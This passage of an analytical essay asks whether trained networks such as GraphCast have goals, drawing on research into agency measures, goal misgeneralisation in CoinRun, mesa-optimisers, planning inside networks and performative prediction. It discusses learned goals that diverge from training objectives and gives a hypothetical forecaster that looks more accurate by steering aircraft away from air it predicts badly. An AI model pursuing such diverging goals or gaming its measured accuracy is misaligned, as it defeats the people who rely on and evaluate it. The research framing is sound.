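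*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reply that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that only twitches on the ground. It perfectly maximises a utility function that equals 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does.

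Critics of Shah mostly accept the logic of his argument. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) says he is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex than he suggests. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

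Training could supply the connection. If a system is rewarded for the results of its actions, training will tend to stop it from going in circles when that loses reward, and the system will come to act as if it ranked outcomes. This is a reasonable argument about the Atari player, but it depends on facts about how the player learned, which the theorems don't provide. It doesn't apply to GraphCast, because GraphCast's training ignored any effects its forecasts might have on the world.

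A measure of goal-directedness must therefore exclude trivial goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives the example of a rock with "the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock". MEG does this by letting the modeller leave the system's own actions out of the list of possible aims. A measure can also penalise complicated goals, so that a goal counts only if it describes the behaviour more simply than the alternatives.

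### Device or agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with a stronger rival than random guessing. They describe a system either as a device, by stating which output follows each input, or as an agent, by stating what it is trying to achieve. They start by treating the two as equally likely and use Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

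A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and D is its probability under the device descriptions.

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device was defined as something whose next move depends on its last move and whatever is in front of it, and an agent as something that heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

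The triangle also counted as a device when it turned at each wall. A simple rule about turning explains this behaviour without reference to wants, though Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say such a triangle "wants to avoid walls". However, the agent descriptions included only the four balloons as goals, so the experiment did not test whether a goal of avoiding walls would have explained the behaviour equally well.

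In the general version of the test, shorter descriptions start with a higher probability. A thermostat is a borderline case because it is about equally simple to describe as a device or as an agent. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is a stronger candidate for agency. It can play well by responding to the board without searching ahead, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of weights, while describing it as an agent that wants to win at Go is very simple.

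"It wants a low squared error" is a much shorter description of GraphCast than a list of its weights, but it isn't enough to predict GraphCast's forecasts. We would also need to describe how the atmosphere behaves, which could take a physics program or decades of records. Go is different because its rules are short and, in principle, enough to work out which moves win.

The device description can also be much shorter than a list of weights. It could consist of the training program, the weather records and the random starting weights, which together would reproduce GraphCast, including its characteristic mistakes. A description of an agent that wants accurate forecasts would leave those mistakes out. Orseau and colleagues also point out that we can turn any description of an agent into one of a device by adding a program that works out what the agent would do. This limits how much shorter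 the agent description can be than the device description, so they suggest counting the time a description takes to run as well as its length.

### Whether the system would adapt

Orseau and colleagues' test is based only on what a system actually does, so a system could pass it by luck. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

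Their example is also a mouse, this time on ice. It chooses to go left or right, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials, it will start going left. It will also switch if they keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

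Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from how it gets it. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse wants cheese, it will stop adapting to the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets any. It will keep adapting if it wants to be on the right regardless of cheese.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish a finished system from the process that made it. A finished thermostat is not an agent because it can't adapt to being connected to a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its creation process together are an agent. Similarly, a frozen reinforcement learner is generally not an agent, but the learner together with its training is.

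The barometer forecaster fails the test on its own. If people swapped the meanings of "rain" and "dry", it would still output the same words, and most of its forecasts would be wrong.

GraphCast with its weights fixed would also fail, but GraphCast combined with its training process would pass, because retraining it on a different loss changed its forecasts to suit the new loss. Kenton and colleagues themselves model one kind of predictor, the critic in a common form of reinforcement learning, as an agent whose utility is the negative of its squared error. The critic predicts the reward that each action will bring, and another part of the system uses these predictions to choose actions.

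The test therefore counts both GraphCast and DQN as agents when we include their training but not once they are frozen, whereas Butlin's instrumental view treats the two differently. Kenton and colleagues think we often need to include the creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. This makes sense for explaining why a network behaves as it does, but less so for predicting how a frozen network will respond to something new, because the process that could have adapted it is no longer running.

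MacDermott and colleagues object that the adaptation test depends on an arbitrary distinction. The modeller must label some variables as "mechanisms", which set how other variables behave, and the same system can count as an agent with these labels but not without them. But MEG, unlike the adaptation test, uses only the situations that a system actually meets, so it can't distinguish a real goal from one that fits the system's behaviour in those situations but would fail to predict it in others. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton and colleagues' might separate the two.

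### Sparse rewards and looking ahead

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that researchers could apply to large networks. They start from sparse rewards, which a system receives in only a few situations and usually has to act for many steps to earn. They therefore call a policy goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to come from optimising a sparse reward than from a less demanding process, such as choosing moves at random.

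In artificial worlds with ten states, classifiers learned to tell optimised policies from random ones. The best clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state. Optimised policies did this less and moved to states that offered more choices, a pattern that earlier work had linked to seeking power.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. The loss counted errors on every token (a word or part of a word) for some versions of the model, and on a single random token in each text for others. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds from their internal activity. On models trained on different mathematics problems, the classifier again rated the one-token models as most sparsely trained, followed by models trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all tokens.

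This shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but it is weak evidence about goals. In the artificial worlds, an agent with sparse rewards has to look ahead because one move leads to the next. A loss that skips most tokens still trains the model to predict text and adds no incentive to plan. By the same standard, a network trained to forecast the temperature at one weather station would seem more goal-directed than GraphCast, whose loss covers the whole globe.

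### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no improved version of these tests will measure an objective property. They remove the cheese from MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example. No strategy then does better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. Every mouse in this grid has a MEG score of 0, which is also the highest score possible there.

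They also ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters could test this by swapping the cheese for another kind, but however many swaps they tried, they could always describe the goal in more detail. With two mice that respond to each other, the causal graph contains loops, and the calculations soon become impractical.

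Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals in any standard form, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

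Some of these objections are weaker than others. The empty grid shows only that we can't learn what a mouse wants by watching it where its choices make no difference. MacDermott and colleagues already say that a score of 0 may reflect a lack of evidence, and an experimenter can put the cheese back. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their method may be to blame for the classifier's failure, and someone who ran the networks on examples from both tasks might well have told them apart.

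The argument about exactly what the mouse wants is harder to answer, but underdetermination of this kind is common in science. Many curves fit any finite set of measurements, and scientists still rule out most of those curves. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* is more optimistic and proposes experiments to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise information about goals.

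Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the results depend on the model we choose, and Kenton and colleagues say the same about their own test. But a result can depend on a choice without being a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, but once we choose, there is one correct answer. Everyone who accepts the description of the barometer forecaster must agree that it scores 0 for the weather and 0.69 for matching the weather.

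Our purpose can also give us a reason to prefer one choice of variables. If we want to know whether a forecaster might influence the world to keep its record good, the relevant variables are those in the world that its forecasts can change. We can't learn this from a high score for matching the weather.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations of many interacting agents. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* also defends a practical approach, in which we define goal-directedness by the range of behaviour that worries us but check for it using what we know about a system's structure and training.

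### Looking inside a language-model agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move through grids one step at a time towards a goal square, using a text map. Its moves were less often optimal on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

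When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

A system pursuing a goal can also fail because it represents its surroundings inaccurately. To check for this, the researchers trained probes, small networks meant to recover information from a larger network's internal activity. The probes reconstructed a rough map of the grid, which usually placed the goal and the model within two squares of their true locations.

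On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed map. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

The evidence has limits. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a wrong map would make some mistakes look sensible. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered its internal activity in every layer at once, so they have not shown that the map they recovered guides those moves. The instructions also stated the model's goal, so the researchers tested how well it pursued a known goal and did not have to discover an unknown one.

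The same method would reveal less about GraphCast. A probe might find that GraphCast's layers represent a storm in slightly the wrong place, and that its forecast follows from the misplaced storm. But a physics-based program that starts from a faulty estimate of the atmosphere also produces forecasts consistent with that estimate. The researchers could combine the language model's reconstructed map with the goal square to work out which move the model should make if it had the goal of getting there, whereas the weather reconstructed from GraphCast would lead to the same forecast whether or not the network had the goal of being right.

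## The CoinRun agent, GraphCast and the search for a learned goal

While a network does what people trained it to do, its behaviour fits both its training objective and any goal it might have. If conditions change and the network stays skilful but heads for a different outcome, its behaviour can suggest a goal that differs from the objective. Researchers have seen this in a video game, and others have since tested weather networks under changed conditions and examined their internal workings.

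### An agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In all these levels the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

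The researchers then moved the coin to random places and tested the agent without further training. It still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

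When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In a separate study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to produce an agent that could collect them anywhere.

To test whether the original agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better. The critic, the part of the system that predicts reward, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's behavior and the critic's estimates therefore followed different proxies for the coin, although both came from training on the same reward.

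The training objective was to collect coins, because the reward measured coins collected. But getting as far right as possible best explains the agent's moves in the changed levels. If we used one word for both, we would have to say that the agent's goal was the coin and also that it ignored the coin. A learned goal is one that a model acquires in training, and it can differ from the training objective even when the reward is specified correctly, as it was here.

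Some doubt remains about whether moving right was a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a case where a system earns little reward and, by a test from Orseau and colleagues, its behaviour is better explained by describing it as an agent than as a device. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a player that kept going to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a player that knew only one route and moved at random elsewhere. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and someone could still describe the CoinRun agent as a device that presses "right" and jumps when something is in the way.

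### Search inside a trained network

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) propose defining an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on a measure it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers in general aren't optimisers either, although training has optimised them for low error.

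Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that give a low loss. If it produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. The objective that guides the network's search is whatever worked well enough in training, so it may differ from the loss. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

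They argue that training is more likely to produce search when a network must deal with many situations that need different solutions. In their simple model, the amount of optimisation available for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the total optimisation that training can supply, and N is the number of situations. The trained network does an amount x of search in each situation, and f(x) is the optimisation training uses to build a network that can do this. The optimisation that remains must be divided among all N situations, while the network can apply all of x to each one.

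For example, suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 1, which gives each situation 50.5 units of optimisation, hardly more than the 50 it would get without search. With 200 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which gives each situation 10 units, all from search, compared with only 5 without it.

By this reasoning, weather forecasting does not obviously favour search. Each forecast starts from an atmospheric state that has never occurred before, but the same physical laws always apply, so one learned rule can cover nearly all cases and N is effectively small. Hubinger and colleagues also expect learned optimisers to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results, and in tasks that involve predicting people, who are optimisers themselves. GraphCast passes only its forecasts from one step of a rollout to the next, and its task does not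 involve predicting people. These are reasons to doubt that it contains a learned optimiser, but confirming this would require examining the network.

### What planning looks like inside a network

In 2019, learned optimisers were largely hypothetical. Researchers have since found something close to them in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

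Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network represents a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, it sometimes paces in circles, which gives it more time to compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same type, trained by reinforcement learning without a built-in planning program. They traced how plans form inside it and showed that altering those plans changes the network's behaviour.

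Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the method in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Each of the network's many channels is a grid of numbers laid out like the game board. A high number on one square of a "right" channel means the player will push a box right from that square. The network first marks squares next to the boxes and targets, then extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

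When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to 37 other channels. By editing the channels that describe box movements, they could get the agent to make a different move in 86.3% of cases.

This comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues describe, because the network develops alternative paths and drops those that fail. The explicit measure that their definition requires is harder to identify. The backward paths start at the targets, and a path's strength helps determine whether it survives, so the network's aim may lie in how it builds plans rather than in a separate formula for scoring them.

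Chess networks also look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, which favour some moves regardless of calculation, can override this look-ahead. Finding a plan inside a network therefore doesn't establish that the plan controls its behaviour.

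In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched directly for a goal. They examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes, always with the cheese near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close by.

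About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. In 40% of cases, this changed the network's preferred move at the point where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11% of cases. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese was more effective, which suggests that the network also tracks it in other ways.

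Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. But the channels might only record where the cheese is, in which case the edits gave the network a false location for the cheese without changing what it pursued. Similarly, a lamp beside a thermostat can change the heating by warming the sensor, while the set temperature stays the same. Either way, the network represents a place and uses that representation to choose moves that lead there, which is better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent's behaviour alone.

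A network can also represent a game in detail without trying to win it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet researchers could read the full state of the board from its internal activity. When they edited that internal board state, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nothing in this training favoured winning, since a legal move may be a terrible one.

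Othello-GPT is a closer parallel to GraphCast than the Sokoban network is because, like GraphCast, it was trained to predict. That training does not rule out planning, however. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead within a single line of text.

### A weather network that had never seen a strong cyclone

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) reports an experiment that resembles moving the coin. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, an early weather network, on records without strong tropical cyclones. They wanted to know whether networks can forecast "gray swans", extreme events that are physically possible but absent from the training records.

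They removed every record in which the sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which took out a quarter of the data and roughly every cyclone of Category 3 or above. To control for the loss of data, they made another dataset of the same size by removing other records at random and keeping the strong cyclones. They made two more datasets, one without strong cyclones only in the western Pacific and one without them only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four datasets and five on the full records, then tested how well the networks forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

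The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of Category 5 cyclones about as well as the others did, but they could not forecast how strong the Category 5 cyclones would become. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong cyclones showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. The networks trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in their training data, they again predicted that it would weaken. Sun and colleagues write that the model "tries to relax" towards the strengths in its training data.

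This behavior looks a little like the CoinRun agent's. The networks kept most of their skill, and their forecasts moved toward a familiar outcome, a cyclone of moderate strength, whether the cyclone started out weak or strong. The forecasts therefore showed some of the plasticity and persistence that philosophers have used to define goals.

But a marble in a bowl shows these features too, and a very simple forecaster would make the same mistake as the networks. Suppose it looks up the most similar cyclone in its records and predicts whatever happened to that one next. If its records include no pressures below 988 hPa, the closest match for a cyclone at 975 hPa might be one that started at 988 and rose to 990. The forecaster would then predict that the new cyclone will weaken, because it lacks examples of strong cyclones and not because it is trying to keep them weak.

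The skills that survived also played different roles. Dodging enemies helped the CoinRun agent reach the end of the level, but forecasting a cyclone's path does nothing to keep FourCastNet's predicted cyclone weak. The path depends largely on large-scale winds, which were common in the training records, so there was no reason for that skill to disappear.

In the regional versions, networks that had seen no strong cyclones in the western Pacific could still predict that cyclones there would intensify, often well past the 970 hPa threshold, because they had seen strong ones elsewhere. If training had given them the goal of producing the familiar outcome for each region, they should have predicted that these cyclones would stay weak. Strong low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in all the datasets, but they work by different physics and did not help the networks predict strong tropical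 cyclones. The networks seem to have learned from examples of similar weather, and failed where they had none.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the same idea to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

Langosco and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell failures of capability from failures of goals in supervised learning, so the experiment can't rule out a learned goal. Still, lost skill explains the results well, and a goal of producing moderate cyclones would add nothing to the explanation.

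Newer networks forecast cyclones much better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext-Cyclones, which Google DeepMind trained on global weather data and a database of historical cyclones. The network predicts the paths, strength and size of cyclones better than leading operational models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent ensemble networks on 178 cyclones. The operational networks outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe.

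Record-breaking weather is still difficult for AI models to forecast, as the title of *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* indicates. If better data repairs a failure, we still can't tell which kind of failure it was, because more varied training levels also repaired the CoinRun agent.

### What researchers have found inside GraphCast

At each point of its internal grid, GraphCast represents the weather as a list of 512 numbers, which every layer updates. It is hard to interpret these numbers one by one because many of them respond to several unrelated things. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, separated them into more meaningful parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features:

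v ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆

Here v is the list of 512 numbers at one point, b is a fixed offset, each w is a feature, and each α is how strongly that feature is present. The autoencoder may use only 32 of the 4,096 features at any one point, so training favors features that can often describe part of what is happening on their own. MacMillan and Ouellette trained it on GraphCast's activity for 40 years of weather, mostly from the eighth of the sixteen layers, without specifying what it should look for. They then compared its features with known weather patterns.

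One feature closely followed tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. Its F1 score was 0.48, while the best of the 512 original numbers scored 0.01. The F1 score combines the share of cyclone points that a feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct. For example, a feature that finds half the cyclone points and is right 46% of the time scores 0.48. That is a good score for such a rare target, since only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone.

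Two other features followed the yearly growth and retreat of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice data, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the extent of the ice from the weather. They stress that they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast does receive the time of year, and a feature that combined season with latitude might follow the ice fairly well without representing it.

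As a control, they trained another autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also varied with the day and the season, because the data contain those rhythms. But they mostly marked regions, whereas the trained network's features corresponded much more closely to weather. Daily or seasonal variation alone is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned something about the atmosphere.

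MacMillan and Ouellette also changed the strength of the cyclone feature in GraphCast's forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. Strengthening the feature made the predicted hurricane stronger, and weakening it had the opposite effect. A 50% increase produced an unrealistic runaway storm. With smaller changes, the predicted storm followed roughly its usual path, died away over land and kept a realistic balance between wind and pressure. GraphCast's forecasts therefore depend on this feature.

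Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, checked whether such results depend on a particular autoencoder. They trained five for each layer and compared the features with 205 cyclones. The autoencoders divided up the information differently, but all spread a cyclone's position, strength and pressure pattern over several features. From the eighth layer onwards, the feature that best marked a cyclone's present position matched its position six hours later more closely than its present one.

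GraphCast therefore represents a future state of the world, as a system with a goal might, but that state is the one it is about to forecast, which any good forecasting method has to work out. The maze network's cheese channels are different because the network's moves bring the agent to the place those channels mark.

### Features that affect the error

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder to find which features matter for accuracy. Some features stay attached to fixed points of GraphCast's internal grid, even when researchers rotate the weather around the globe. Removing one of these raised the two-day forecast error by 19%, or 1.50 metres in the height at which air pressure reaches 500 hPa. Removing an ordinary feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. Many of the other grid features mattered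 less, but this one shows that a feature can matter to the forecast without corresponding to anything in the weather.

Gu and Last also studied seven cyclones that intensified quickly, a type whose strength GraphCast tends to underestimate. They adjusted one feature associated with convection, or rising moist air, and another associated with rotation near the surface. When they reduced either feature to its normal level on storm-free days, the predicted fall in a cyclone's central pressure shrank by a median of 2.5 to 3.0 hPa. Doing the same to control features that were active about as often shrank it by less than 0.1 hPa.

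Amplifying the convection feature cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last chose the best setting for each cyclone after seeing the results. Amplifying it by a factor of 2.5 cut the error for Ida by 71% but raised it by 164% for Typhoon Haishen. When they chose each cyclone's setting from the results for the other six, the median error was 7.43 hPa, worse than the 6.40 hPa of the unmodified forecasts.

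The rotation feature was more reliable, with a median error of 2.54 hPa under the same rule. A simple correction did slightly better, at 2.28 hPa, by adding the average error for the other six cyclones to the forecast pressure without changing the network's internal activity.

Gu and Last greatly reduced GraphCast's error by amplifying a feature, but they chose cyclones that they already knew had intensified quickly. A forecast has to allow for the chance that a cyclone will not intensify, and amplifying the feature for cyclones that don't could make GraphCast's forecasts worse. So the result doesn't show that GraphCast misses an easy way to lower its error overall, which might count against the idea that it pursues low error. The result doesn't support that idea either, since people chose both the measure of success and the changes that improved it.

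### What it would take to find a goal

The features that researchers have identified in GraphCast represent weather, location, season and the network's own grid. None is known to represent an outcome that GraphCast pursues. However, the researchers were not looking for goals. They labelled the features by comparing them with weather data, so they could easily have failed to recognise a feature that represented something else. Gu and Last's grid feature shows that such features can matter.

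Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) found patterns in GraphCast that seem to correspond to humidity and large atmospheric waves, but they note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* that few researchers have yet applied interpretability methods to weather networks. Arghal and colleagues say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals, even to systems that clearly act. The failure to find a goal in GraphCast is therefore weak evidence that it has none. The stronger reasons to doubt that it has one come from its task and training.

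A weather model can be part of a system that searches for a particular outcome. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) wanted to turn Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the United States in 2012. They wrote a loss function for the target storm and used gradient descent to make small changes to the starting weather. The weather model then predicted a storm that followed a path like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. The researchers chose the target and a separate program searched for it, while the weather model only predicted what would follow from each starting state.

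To show that GraphCast itself had a goal, researchers would have to find both the target and the process that steers towards it inside the network. They would first need a candidate outcome that the network's outputs can affect. During a rollout, those outputs affect only its own later inputs, so one candidate is a state of the atmosphere from which the next step is easy to forecast. Rollout training could in principle favour steering towards such a state.

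They would then have to distinguish a target from a prediction and from an ordinary working part. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target but not how well it reaches that target, whereas removing its sensor only makes it work badly. If a feature set GraphCast's target, changing the feature should redirect the forecasts towards a different outcome, by different means in different weather, and GraphCast should be just as good at reaching that outcome. Removing the grid feature only made the forecasts worse, as we would expect from damage to a working part. Gu and Last did not test whether adjusting it in other ways would redirect the forecasts.

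Such a test would also need controls like theirs, because any large enough change to a network's activity can alter its output. GraphCast's training provides another control. For most of that training, the loss covered only single-step forecasts, so nothing yet favoured outputs that made the next step easier to forecast. If researchers found a feature that seemed to steer the finished network towards easily forecast weather, they could check whether it was already there, with the same effect, before rollout training began.

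## Forecasts that change the events they predict

GraphCast's forecasts can also affect the world, because people act on them. A hurricane forecast hardly changes the hurricane, but it can lead people to evacuate a coastline, use more electricity or reroute aircraft. If engineers score a network on how well it predicts these responses, its own forecasts help determine the outcomes it is scored against.

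Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, called predictions "performative" if they influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts that the borrower may default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Forecasts can also make themselves wrong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of drivers who jam the route that a traffic forecast recommends. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that this is sometimes the purpose, since doctors predict an illness partly to prevent it.

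### Contrail forecasts that reroute aircraft

Contrails are the ice clouds that aircraft leave in cold, humid air, and many of them trap heat. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe in early 2025. A network trained on satellite records of contrails used an ordinary weather forecast to estimate where contrails were likely to form. Flight-planning software weighed the predicted contrails along with fuel and delays, and offered dispatchers a route that avoided some of the contrails.

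The 112 flights that followed such a route had a contrail rate 62% lower than the control group's. Most dispatchers kept to the usual plan, so the reduction across all 1,232 eligible flights was only 11.6%. The 62% figure may overstate the effect of the forecasts, because dispatchers used the new routes less when they were busy, and the storms that keep them busy may also affect contrails. When the researchers compared the routes flown with alternative plans for the same flights, they estimated a reduction of 49%.

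The forecasts therefore changed where contrails formed, but the planning software, not the network, steered the aircraft. The software searched for cheap routes using a contrail price that people had set at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Training rewarded the network for matching past satellite records, but not for contrails that aircraft avoided.

Under a different arrangement, the network's measured accuracy could depend on the routes aircraft take. Suppose engineers chose between versions of the network by counting errors only along the routes aircraft flew. A version that labelled hard-to-predict air as risky would divert aircraft around it, so its errors in that air would not be counted. It would look more accurate than a version that predicted the same air as well as possible without diverting aircraft.

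Larger trials will make such choices matter more. Fortune (2026) reports that a British trial will use Google's forecasts to reroute hundreds of flights over the north-eastern Atlantic over two winters. *Operation Blue Skies*, an account of the trial by the research group Contrails.org, says that the effect of many aircraft avoiding contrails in the same airspace is still largely unexplored.

### A fuel shortage that the forecast helps to cause

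After a storm warning, drivers who expect a fuel shortage fill their tanks, and this makes a shortage more likely. Suppose that when the published forecast gives a shortage the probability p, its actual chance is

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

Publishing a forecast of 0 leaves the probability of a shortage at 0.2, and publishing a forecast of 1 raises it to 0.8. In general, publishing a forecast of p makes the probability 0.2 + 0.6p. A fixed point is a forecast that comes true once published, which for a probability means that it equals the probability it produces. The only fixed point here is 0.5, so a well-informed forecaster could not publish any other forecast and still believe it.

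Now score the forecast by squared error, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0. The expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p)

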